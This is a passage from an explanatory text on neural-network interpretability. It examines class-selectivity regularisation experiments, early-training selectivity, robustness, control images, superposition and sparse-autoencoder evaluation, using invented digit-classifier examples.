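Ordinary training of a classifier minimises the loss described earlier, the average of −ln p, which is also called the cross-entropy. Leavitt and Morcos subtract a second term:

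loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity index)

The experimenter sets α before training. At zero, training is ordinary. If α is negative, subtracting the term adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity. If α is positive, training rewards it. Suppose one set of weights has a cross-entropy of 0.20 and a mean index of 0.35, and another has 0.25 and 0.22:

| α | Loss of the first set | Loss of the second set | Training prefers |
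|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | the first |
| −1 | 0.55 | 0.47 | the second |
| +1 | −0.15 | 0.03 | the first |

With α at −1, training accepts slightly worse predictions in exchange for less selective units.

The mean index averages units within each layer, then averages across all layers except the output layer. Deeper layers have more units and would otherwise dominate the mean. For example, if a layer of 64 units averages 0.2 and a layer of 512 averages 0.6, the mean is 0.4, whereas averaging over all 576 units would give 0.56. Each unit in the small layer therefore counts eight times as much as each unit in the large one.

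Training adjusts weights in small steps, so a score used in training must change smoothly with the weights. The selectivity index does, but top-K purity doesn't, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the ranking of the images unchanged.

For a selective unit, a negative α mostly encourages responses to other classes. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 1.0 on its preferred class and 0.1 on the rest has an index of 0.82. Raising the 0.1 by 0.01 lowers the index about ten times as much as lowering the 1.0 by 0.01.

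During training, the penalty uses only the current batch of images. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a batch is 256 images, or about 26 per class. By the rough noise formula given earlier, a unit with no class preference would score about 0.17 on such a batch if its standard deviation equalled its mean. The penalty therefore also discourages variation unrelated to class.

### Accuracy with less selectivity and with more

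Leavitt and Morcos tested three convolutional networks: ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of photographs, with 500 training images each), and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starts. They kept the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy on validation images, then measured accuracy and selectivity on the test images.

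| Network | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, α = 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| ResNet18, α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| ResNet18, α = −3 | 0.12 | not significantly different from α = 0 |
| ResNet20, α = 0 | 0.22 | baseline |
| ResNet20, α = −1 | 0.07 | slightly below baseline (p = 0.03) |
| ResNet20, stronger penalty | about 0.01 | about 2 points below baseline |
| VGG16, α = 0 | 0.35 | baseline |
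| VGG16, two stronger penalties | 0.07 and 0.03 | about 0.5 and 1 point below baseline |

In ResNet18, every tested penalty from −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy significantly. Beyond −3.5, where the mean selectivity index was about 0.10, accuracy fell progressively further below that of ordinary training.

The ResNet18 result doesn't show that a network can do without selective units, since a layer of 512 units with a mean index of 0.22 could include as many as 112 with an index of 1.0. The lowest ResNet20 setting is better evidence, because a layer of 64 units with a mean of 0.01 can't contain even one. That network still classified well with almost no selectivity as measured by the index, losing about two points of accuracy.

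The penalty's effect also depended on which layers it was applied to. Applying it only to the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little or no difference to ResNet20's. Applying it only to the last three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

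Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest strength tested, α = 0.1. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. At a strength of 2, networks trained against selectivity were 6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained for it.

Training could raise the index in two uninteresting ways, and either might explain the loss of accuracy. One is to kill units, which leaves fewer working units in the network. ResNet20 did have more dead units as α increased. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so that units can recover. No dead units remained, but accuracy still collapsed.

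The other way is to make units silent on nearly every image, as unit A is. But at α = 0.7, when accuracy had already dropped by 5 points, most ResNet20 units still responded to over 80% of the images. In ResNet18, the share of units silent on at least half the images exceeded a tenth only at α = 10 and above. The harm therefore began well before either side effect was large enough to explain it.

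### Selectivity hidden in combinations of units

A penalty on single units might just make a network store the same information in another form. Two invented digit classifiers show how. Each has ten hidden units, one per digit:

- **Network On.** Each unit gives 1 on its own digit and 0 on the other nine. The network answers with the digit whose unit is highest.
- **Network Off.** Each unit gives 0 on its own digit and 1 on the other nine. The network answers with the digit whose unit is lowest.

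Both networks classify every image correctly. The units have an index of 1.0 in Network On and 0.06 in Network Off, so the penalty strongly favours Network Off, even though that network still has one unit for each digit. A network could also spread each digit over several units, so that only a weighted combination of them is selective.

Leavitt and Morcos first tested for this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two layers' responses to the same images. CCA ignores any reversible recoding made up of weighted sums and added constants, so the CCA distance between Network On and Network Off would be zero.

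If the penalty only recoded the activations, a penalised network should be no further from an ordinary network than from another penalised one. Each setting had 20 networks, which gave 190 pairs of penalised networks and 400 mixed pairs of one penalised and one ordinary network. The mixed pairs were further apart than the penalised pairs at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at every strength except −0.1 in ResNet18. Stronger penalties widened the gap.

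The result suggests that the penalty did more than recode the activations, but it does not suggest that the difference consisted of lost selectivity. The comparison also omits the distances between ordinary networks. If ordinary networks vary more among themselves than penalised ones do, that alone could put the mixed pairs further apart.

For their second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer directly for selectivity. They looked for a set of mutually perpendicular weighted combinations of units, as many as the layer had units, with the highest average selectivity index. They chose the combinations using validation images and measured their selectivity on test images. This search would reveal the selectivity hidden in Network Off, because reversing the sign of its activations and adding 1 turns it into Network On.

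Averaged over the network, the selectivity of the best combinations of units fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had not simply moved all the selectivity from single units into combinations. The combinations were still more selective than single units, but part of that gap may be artificial because the method subtracts each combination's lowest value to avoid negative activations. As with single units, this subtraction changes the selectivity index by an amount that depends on one image.

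In the last two convolutional layers, the selectivity of the best combinations of units was almost the same whatever the penalty. We should expect this in an accurate network. Each output of a ResNet is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps in its last convolutional layer, and the output for a class has to be highest on inputs from that class, so selective combinations must exist in that layer. The penalty can remove class preferences from single units near the output, but not from the layer as a whole.

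Top-K purity provided a further check. Leavitt and Morcos set K to the number of test images per class, which was 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Tiny ImageNet. The penalty lowered purity as well as the index in both ResNets. Purity ignores constant offsets, so they can't be the whole explanation for the lower index. (Purity wouldn't catch Network Off, since each of its units ties on nine digits.)

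### Selectivity in the first epochs

Ordinary training produces much more selectivity than accurate networks seem to need. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues looked for the reason by following ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. They call the network's four successive groups of layers modules 4 to 7.

Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, and the rise was visible after only 2,000 batches. In modules 4 to 6 it then fell within a few epochs and levelled off, but it stayed high in module 7, next to the output. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from this first phase.

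They tested whether the units matter more at that stage by removing units from one module at a time, most selective first, at different epochs. To compare epochs, they rescaled each accuracy curve to run from 0 to 100. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective units did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. The difference was less clear in module 5. Removing units in random order did about the same damage across epochs.

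In modules 4 to 6, removing random units did more damage than removing class-selective units at every epoch, although the selective units were more important early in training than late. Removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones only in module 7.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in modules 4 to 6 at different times, with α at −20. The combinations of timing are easiest to compare side by side:

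| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | Ordinary accuracy |
| First four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 5 onwards | Almost ordinary accuracy |
| From the start onwards | Clearly lower accuracy, with no recovery in 60 epochs |

Starting the penalty after one, two, three or four epochs also had little effect, so the sensitive period seems to be the first epoch. A mild penalty of −1 had about the same effect whether it began at the start or at epoch 5. The harm appeared at −5 and was much larger at −10 and −20.

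Ranadive and colleagues call early selectivity critical to successful training, but the table supports a weaker claim. The network that had the penalty for only four epochs caught up, and the harm lasted only when a strong penalty began at the start of training and stayed on. Early selectivity seems to help a network reach a good solution quickly. A network that misses it can still recover, though this may be hard if selectivity remains suppressed.

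These results narrow the earlier conclusion. A finished network can be accurate with little selectivity in its early and middle layers, but standard training may pass through a selective phase first. The mild penalties that did not harm ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet may have left enough selectivity during that phase. Changing selectivity may also slow training. Leavitt and Morcos found that ResNet18 needed 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy without a penalty or reward, and up to 51 with settings between −2 and 1.

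It is uncertain why early selectivity should help. Ranadive and colleagues found that module 4 and the last layers arranged images very similarly during the first epochs, but much less so later. They think this suggests that the network is close to linear at first, meaning that its layers do little more than form weighted sums. They speculate that class preferences in early layers could then pass almost directly to the output through a ResNet's shortcut connections and serve as a crude first solution.

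Two findings complicate this interpretation. First, in the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, yet penalising it from the start still did more harm than penalising it from epoch 5. Second, the first epochs also matter for some other interventions. Ranadive and colleagues cite work by Golatkar and colleagues in which some other forms of regularisation (constraints meant to prevent overfitting) had little effect when introduced after the early phase. An equally strong penalty on a property unrelated to class might therefore show the same pattern. Testing such a penalty would show how much of the effect is specific to selectivity.

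Rewarding selectivity for the first four epochs lowered accuracy, and so did rewarding it for only one epoch.

### Damaged and manipulated images

All these comparisons measured accuracy on clean images. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses the same method to test accuracy on altered images. The effect of selectivity on this accuracy depends on whether the alterations are average-case or worst-case.

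The first kind of alteration was ordinary damage such as noise, blur or changed contrast. The test sets contained 15 types for Tiny ImageNet and 19 for CIFAR-10, each at five levels of severity. ResNet18 averaged 13.5% accuracy on the damaged images without a penalty and 17% with α at −2, a relative gain of about 26%. In the earlier experiments, accuracy on clean images rose by at most about 4% in relative terms, so better general accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The penalty helped with all 15 types of damage in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in ResNet50, and 14 of 19 in ResNet20.

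The second kind was deliberate attack. The attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. The two methods tested were the fast gradient sign method, which does this once, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats it in small steps. Less selective networks stayed ahead under weak attacks because they were more accurate to begin with, but they did worse than more selective networks under stronger attacks.

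Making a network more robust also seems to change its selectivity. Training with AugMix, a technique that mixes altered copies of each image to make networks more robust to damaged images, lowered selectivity by about as much as an α of −0.1 or −0.2. Training on images altered by PGD raised selectivity, and stronger alterations raised it more. These methods change many other things about a network, so selectivity might still be a side effect of whatever makes the network robust.

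Leavitt and Morcos looked for the mechanism in how activations respond to small changes in the pixels. In low-selectivity networks, a given small change in the input changed the outputs more, and the units varied less in how strongly they responded. An attacker can exploit this because small changes to any image can shift the activations of many units. In a highly selective network, the units that respond strongly to a change differ more from image to image.

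They also counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variance in each layer's activations. Low-selectivity networks used more directions in their early layers, and the effects of altering the image were also spread over more directions. Effects of attacks were spread over more directions than those of ordinary damage. This fits the idea that spreading information over many units dilutes random damage but gives an attacker more to exploit. However, this is a correlation across networks and doesn't establish the mechanism.

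Accuracy was similar at every value of α on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, so the pattern does not hold for all difficult images.

Losing most of its selectivity can therefore do a network little harm on clean images but make it perform worse under attack, so any claim that selectivity is unnecessary has to specify the task.

### From "unnecessary" to "unused"

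Writing about this work for a general audience, Meta AI (2020) argued that if networks can learn to recognise cats equally well without cat neurons, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. It compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. Leavitt and Morcos likewise suggested in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that class selectivity may be a red herring.

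An ordinary network may depend on its selective units even if a differently trained network works without them, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the training experiments. Network Off recognises every 7 without a unit that prefers 7s. Network On has such a unit, and if we fix it at zero, all ten units are inactive on a 7, leaving no activation from which to identify the digit. Ablation can test whether an ordinary network depends on its selective units, and in the ablations of selected groups described earlier, some did.

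The two networks also respond differently to ablation. With its 7 unit fixed at zero, Network Off still classifies 7s correctly, but 7 ties with the right answer on the other nine digits. Knowing how one network works can therefore be a poor guide to another with the same accuracy, so we can't infer how accurate classifiers work in general from selective units in one network.

The two-point gain in ResNet18 may not show that selectivity itself had been lowering the network's accuracy. The penalty may have acted as a general regulariser, like weight decay, which can improve accuracy on new images by making it harder to fit the training images too closely. As calculated above, the penalty discourages any large variation in activation, not just variation between classes.

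Rewarding selectivity also constrains training, and it lowered accuracy at every strength, so the direction of the constraint matters. This result doesn't separate the effect of losing class preference from the effect of losing variation in general, because the reward encourages both class preference and variation. A better control would calculate the penalty with the class labels shuffled within each batch, which would discourage much of the same variation without singling out the real classes. Leavitt and Morcos don't report such a control, or a comparison with an ordinary regulariser of similar strength.

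This objection affects only the claim that selectivity is harmful. Regardless of how the penalty works, it produced accurate networks whose individual units have little selectivity, and one such network is enough to show that high selectivity isn't necessary for accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos found that adding selectivity to an ordinary network lowered its accuracy at every strength tested. This finding is more useful than the conclusion they also draw from it, that selectivity isn't sufficient for good performance. The conclusion is correct, but few people would claim otherwise, because a unit can be highly selective for one class while the network confuses all the others.

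The evidence comes from convolutional networks that classify photographs. Ranadive and colleagues extended it from Tiny ImageNet to the full ImageNet, but Leavitt and Morcos co-wrote that study too, so it isn't an independent replication. Both groups caution that the results may not carry over to other tasks.

The same experiment on MNIST would take little compute, and it could combine the selectivity penalty with unit removal. One would train fully connected networks with and without the penalty, check that they are equally accurate, and then remove the group of units that prefers each digit, one group at a time. If removing the 7 group reduced accuracy on 7s much more than removing matched random groups did, but only in the networks trained without the penalty, those networks would be using selective units that they did not need to reach the same accuracy.

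## Why a selective unit may not represent the digit

A unit can respond most to sevens, well above chance and on held-out images, without representing the digit 7. To conclude that it represents the digit, we have to assume that it responds to the whole digit rather than a part of it, that its preference extends beyond the images and labels tested, that its top images are typical of everything that activates it, and that later layers use its activation as evidence of a seven. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the unit's selectivity score is high.

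### A seven or a top bar

Digits consist of strokes, and class labels alone can't separate a preference for a digit from a preference for a stroke that mostly occurs in that digit. As an invented example, suppose the top bar has a length of 1 on every 7, 0.5 on every 5 and 0 on the other digits. Suppose also that only 7s have a long diagonal stroke, again with a length of 1. Two units respond to these strokes:

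bar unit = 4 × bar

two-stroke unit = max(0, 4 × bar + 4 × diagonal − 4)

On the test set, the bar unit gives 4.0 on 7s, 2.0 on 5s and 0 on everything else. Its selectivity index is 0.90 and its recall at perfect precision is 1.0, so it passes even the strictest test for a seven unit. The two-stroke unit gives 4.0 on 7s and 0 on the rest, so its index is 1.0. Neither of the bar unit's scores shows that it would respond just as strongly to a bar with nothing beneath it.

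Something similar seems to happen in large image networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that units selective for bodies were highly sensitive to whether limbs were visible, and they suggest that these units give disproportionate weight to surface cues such as exposed skin. Such a unit will look selective for bodies on any image set where most bodies have bare arms or legs.

### Control images

A control image keeps some properties of the digit and changes others. For the two invented units, the results would be:

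| Image | Bar unit | Two-stroke unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 with a crossbar | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 with half the top bar erased | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top bar alone | 4.0 | 0 |
| Diagonal alone | 0 | 0 |
| Capital Z | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Showing the top bar of a 7 alone distinguishes a unit that detects the bar from one that needs both the bar and the diagonal. Erasing the bar does not, because both units need it. A crossed 7 tests whether a unit covers different ways of writing the digit. A drop in activation would mean that the unit follows the uncrossed style, but steady activation is compatible with both units. A capital Z also has a top bar and a diagonal, so even the two-stroke unit responds to it fully.

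Shifting a 7 by a few pixels tests whether a unit's response depends on the digit's position. A unit in the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pixel, so a sharp drop in activation after a small shift suggests that it matches ink at particular places. That can work well on MNIST, where the digits are centred. In a convolutional feature map, the response moves with the digit and its average over all positions barely changes, so passing the shift test is little evidence that a convolutional unit represents the digit.

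Controls for a "nine" unit are harder to interpret. Opening the loop of a 9 should stop a loop detector from responding, but it also makes the digit look more like a 4, which should reduce the response of a true nine unit. Recording the network's classification helps. If the unit stops responding while the network still classifies the opened digit as a 9, the unit probably detects the loop, but if the classification also changes, the result is ambiguous.

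If a unit is selective for 9s, its responses to other digits with loops help show which feature it detects. A general loop detector should also respond to 0s, 6s and 8s. A unit that responds to 8s but not to 0s or 6s may detect a loop in the upper half of the image. If it doesn't respond to 8s either, the feature would have to be something like "an upper loop with no loop below it". That is close to a description of a 9, so it matters less whether we say the unit detects the feature or the digit.

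### Measuring the strokes

Drawing controls by hand is slow, and it is easy to draw only the ones that suit a hypothesis. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) provides software that measures the stroke length, stroke thickness, slant, width and height of any MNIST digit. The software enlarges the image, converts it to pure black and white and reduces the digit to a skeleton, a thin line along the middle of each stroke. Stroke length is the length of the skeleton, and thickness is twice the average distance from the skeleton to the nearest edge. Slant is the angle of sideways shear that would make the digit upright. *LeapFactual* (2025), which generates altered images to explain a classifier's decisions, uses these measures in its evaluation.

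These measures can expose confounds that are hard to see in a gallery of images. The digit 1 is much narrower than the others and has a shorter pen stroke, so a unit that prefers 1s might simply follow width. A partial correlation, which Castro and colleagues use to study image-generating networks, can separate the two. It measures how closely two quantities are related when a third stays constant. For a unit's activation a, a label l that is 1 for the digit 1 and 0 otherwise, and the width w, it is

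r(a, l, with w constant) = (r_al − r_aw × r_lw) / √((1 − r_aw²) × (1 − r_lw²))

Suppose the unit's activation correlates at 0.45 with the label 1 and at −0.70 with width, and the label correlates at −0.60 with width. The correlation between activation and label falls to 0.05 when width is held constant. Activation still correlates at −0.60 with width when the label is held constant, so the unit is more active on 1s because they are narrow.

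The method captures only linear relationships, and Castro and colleagues warn that a value near zero doesn't mean two quantities are unrelated, because several overlapping variables may share the effect. A simpler check is to look at one digit at a time. If a unit's activation rises as 1s get narrower, and it also responds to unusually narrow 7s, width explains its activation better than digit class does. The five measures do not include loops or crossbars, so anyone interested in those has to label them separately.

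The same software can also alter digits by thinning the strokes by about 70%, doubling their thickness, adding a local swelling, or cutting three narrow breaks away from the ends and junctions of the strokes. Some of these breaks will open the loop of a 9, and others will only interrupt its tail. Comparing a unit's activation on these two kinds of broken 9 separates the effect of opening the loop from the general effect of damage.

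Distorting digits can reduce a network's overall accuracy enough to matter. Castro and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units on ordinary digits, and its accuracy was about 7 points lower on swollen and broken ones. Control images with extreme stroke thickness can cause a similar problem. A LeNet-5 trained only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels was much more uncertain about digits with strokes thicker than about 5 pixels. An odd response to a very thick 7 may therefore reflect the image's unfamiliarity more than what the unit detects.

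Researchers can also fool themselves by choosing controls after looking at a unit's responses. Dipani and Ratan Murty avoided this by forming their hypotheses on one network and one person's brain scans, then testing them on 10 other networks, 7 other people and new images, where some of the hypotheses failed.

### Missing classes and other datasets

Both invented units respond to the letter Z, but no score calculated on MNIST can show this because MNIST contains no Zs. Testing the units on EMNIST would show it, because EMNIST adds handwritten capital and lower-case letters from the same NIST source. Another common substitute, notMNIST, would not help because it has only the letters A to J, in many typefaces.

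It is less clear what a response to a Z would prove. *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)* describes a digit classifier that received a 1 rotated by increasing amounts. Between about 65 and 90 degrees in one direction, the network classified it as a 7 with more than 75% confidence. The output unit for 7 therefore responded to something that was not a 7, even though it was trained to detect sevens. So a hidden unit's response to an unfamiliar image does not entirely rule out that it represents 7, but it does limit the claim to "seven, as opposed to the other nine digits".

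A unit's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset, and the clearest evidence of this comes from text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) recorded activations in the last layer of the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from novels, a character was taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

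Unit 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists of a unit's top sentences, compared with 4 of the 29 random lists. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. (The 25 lists are spread over all four collections, so this average probably comes from only a handful of units.)

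Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the test with random directions in place of single units. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 resulting lists of top-activating sentences. A clear theme in such a list is therefore little evidence that a unit is special, since random directions usually produce one too.

Their explanation is partly geometric. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together there. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a subject even if that subject is unrelated to what the direction tracks elsewhere.

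Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five levels of activation for each unit and counted how often common words appeared at each level. For about 2% of the pairs of units and words, in all four collections, the word's frequency steadily rose or steadily fell as activation increased. If the collections were independent, chance would produce this in fewer than one in a million pairs. BERT does seem to have some consistent directions, but they are difficult to find by reading the sentences with the highest activation.

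The group recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. For digits, one could first describe a unit's top images separately for the two kinds of MNIST writers, census employees and students, and then for digits from another source. If the descriptions differ, the unit probably responds to something about the handwriting.

### Below the top images

Even on one dataset, the top images show only a unit's strongest responses. A unit might give 5.0 on ten of the hundred sevens, 2.0 on the other 90 sevens and on every 4 and 9, and 0 on everything else. Its top-10 purity would be 1.0 and its selectivity index 0.68, but 200 of the 300 images that activate it would be 4s and 9s, and they would account for 63% of its total activation. Later layers receive the 2.0s as well as the 5.0s, so calling the unit a seven unit leaves out most of what it passes on.

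Real digit units can respond to several classes in this way. *PAD* shows one unit, in a layer of 128, that was practically silent on six of the ten digits, so it responded to four. The images that activate it most might show only one of those four digits.

Images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible can be even less typical. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Huszár's example of a unit that responds to pictures of random noise. The image generated for this unit may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the speckled images that normally activate it.

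A better sample would include images from across the unit's activation range, such as ten near the maximum, ten near half the maximum and ten near a tenth of it. If the images near half the maximum are no longer sevens, the label "seven" describes only the unit's strongest activations.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) offers an explanation. It treats a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a particular ratio of activations across the units. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which the paper calls superposition.

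Two units are enough for three features. Suppose a top bar activates only unit 1, a closed loop activates only unit 2, and an upright stroke activates both. The next layer can recover the features with three ReLU units:

bar reading = max(0, unit 1 − unit 2)

loop reading = max(0, unit 2 − unit 1)

upright reading = max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1)

| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Bar reading | Loop reading | Upright reading |
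|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upright stroke | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bar and loop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only one feature is present, all three readings are correct. But a bar and a loop together produce the same activations as an upright stroke, so the next layer responds to both in the same way. Elhage and colleagues call this error interference, and it is rare if the features are rare. If a bar and a loop each appear independently in 10% of images, they appear together in 1%, but if each appears in half the images, they appear together in 25%.

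Unit 1 responds to both bars and upright strokes, so neither label alone describes it. But if bars activated it twice as strongly as strokes did, the images that activated it most would all contain bars, and it would look like a pure bar detector.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They caution that it's very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

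Digit classes would suit superposition well because each is absent from about 90% of MNIST images and two digits never appear in the same image. But a layer of 128 units is easily large enough for each of the ten digits to have its own unit. The ReLU also makes features more likely to line up with single units, because it acts on each unit separately.

*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can lead to polysemantic units even when a network has more units than features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) predicts that rare features will share directions more readily than frequent ones. In a digit classifier, that could apply more to unusual ways of writing a 7 than to the digit itself.

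A unit that responds to several digits isn't necessarily polysemantic. Unit C responds equally to 4s and 9s, possibly because both have a long stroke on the right. It would then have a single meaning when described in terms of strokes, even though it has two in terms of digits. If that stroke activates the unit fully when shown alone, the shared feature explains its response to both digits.

### What sparse autoencoders change

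If features are overlapping directions, it makes more sense to look for the directions than to label the units. Sparse autoencoders try to do this. They have to rebuild a layer's original activations from a list of active features, and training keeps that list short. With the three readings in the example as the features, the rebuilt activations are

(unit 1, unit 2) = bar × (1, 0) + loop × (0, 1) + upright × (1, 1)

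For an image with a bar and a loop, the autoencoder's list contains only an upright stroke. The rebuilt activations are still correct, at (1, 1), and the list is sparser than the correct one, with one entry instead of two. An autoencoder can therefore meet both of its training goals, accurate reconstruction and sparsity, without finding the features in the image.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in 27 sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of three image networks. Their reconstructions explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but their interpretability scores were mostly low. Two of those scores, which use quite different methods, were uncorrelated.

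The MonoSemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to images that strongly activate the autoencoder feature. It needs no labels or fixed cut-off for the top images, but it does need a separate image network to measure the similarity.

The choice of network used to compare images can inflate the MonoSemanticity score. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the average similarity between images in a general photograph collection, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The average was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. The MonoSemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. Like a selectivity score, a MonoSemanticity score is hard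 to interpret without knowing what unrelated images would get.

Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that doesn't need an outside network. They describe each image by the set of autoencoder features active on it. The similarity of two images is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it.

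This alternative still can't distinguish a feature for a digit from a feature for one of its strokes. A top-bar feature and a seven feature would be active on nearly the same images and so get nearly the same score. A clean loop feature would probably score lower than either, because 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s have little else in common. The score depends on whether a feature's images are alike in every respect, not on whether the feature has one meaning. It also measures similarity using the autoencoder's own features, which may be the ones in doubt.

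The other score in the comparison by Chiaburu and colleagues measures how well a description of a feature predicts its activation. A captioning model generates captions for 16 patches of each image, and a language model uses the captions and activations for five of the top ten images to generate a description of the feature's likely meaning. It then uses this description to predict the activations on the other five top images and on five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

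Captions seem to carry useful information, because shuffling them reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero. In a small survey with 16 participants, two features and 14 usable images, the model's scores correlated at 0.62 with people's scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

The choice of images has the same problem as top images. Suppose an autoencoder feature behaved like the unit that gives 5.0 on ten sevens and 2.0 on the remaining sevens and every 4 and 9. Five random images would contain only one 4 or 9 on average, so the description "seven" could score well. Replacing some of the random images with ones that moderately activate the feature would make the test harder to pass.

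### Information that later layers ignore

Selectivity scores leave out a unit's outgoing weights, which determine how the network uses its activation. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer gives 4.0 on every 7 and 0 otherwise. Three possible sets of weights to the ten outputs have very different effects:

| Weight to output 7 | Weight to output 1 | Weight to each other output | Effect on an image of a 7 |
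|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Adds 2.0 to the sum for 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None, because softmax ignores an equal increase in every sum |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Subtracts 2.0 from the sum for 1 |

The unit's selectivity index is 1.0 in every row. In the second row, the network's answers don't depend on the unit, although its outgoing weights aren't zero. In the third row, the network uses the unit as evidence against a 1. This may prevent some sevens from being misclassified, but it is a narrower function than recognising sevens.

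A linear probe trained on this unit would identify sevens equally well in each case, because the probe learns its own weights instead of using the network's. This may explain why Hayne and colleagues could read a class from groups of units whose removal did no damage. They warn that probe-based interpretation methods may pick out directions that have very little effect on performance.

Another possible explanation is that the unit is redundant. Raising its activation can distinguish a redundant unit from an ignored one. If we set the unit to 4.0 on images of other digits, a redundant seven unit should still raise the sum for 7 relative to the other outputs, while an ignored unit should not. Leavitt and Morcos recommend making predictions of this kind. Their example to follow is a study of image-generating networks by Bau and colleagues, in which changing certain units controlled whether features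 such as windows or people appeared.

### The case for a semantic reading

Defenders of meaningful units can accept all these objections and still point to units that survive careful testing. Elhage and colleagues cite several extremely detailed studies of a few units, notably curve detectors in an image classifier, that were meant to answer the sceptics. They also note that units responding to the same properties appear in different networks. That would be surprising if the patterns were accidents of one training run or one set of top images.

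The strongest support comes from combining control images with ablation. Leavitt and Morcos originally worded their prediction of proportional damage for visual features such as curves, so we can test it on strokes as well as digits. For a unit that prefers 9s, the rival readings then make different predictions:

| Images | If the unit detects loops | If the unit represents 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9s with a closed loop | Strong response, damage when removed | Strong response, damage when removed |
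| 9s with an open loop | Weak response, little damage | Strong response, damage when removed |
| 8s | Strong response, some damage | Weak response, little damage |

The open-loop 9s should be ones that the intact network classifies correctly, since otherwise there is no accuracy to lose. If both the responses and the damage match the right-hand column, including on new handwriting, it would be hard to argue that the unit only detects loops. If only the responses match, the unit carries information about 9s that the network may not need.

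When removing a unit causes errors on the images it seems to detect, this supports a single meaning only if other images are largely unaffected. In the superposition example, removing unit 1 makes the network miss bars, but it also turns every upright stroke into a loop. Measuring only the images with bars would make unit 1 look like a bar detector.

No unit responds correctly to every possible image, and even the output unit for 7 failed on a rotated 1. For a classifier that has only had to choose among ten digits, representing a 7 may just mean detecting the combination of strokes that distinguishes it from the other nine. By that standard, the two-stroke unit represents 7 and the bar unit does not. This seems reasonable for images of digits. For other images, it is more useful to describe the two-stroke unit as detecting strokes, because that description correctly predicts that it will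 respond to a Z.
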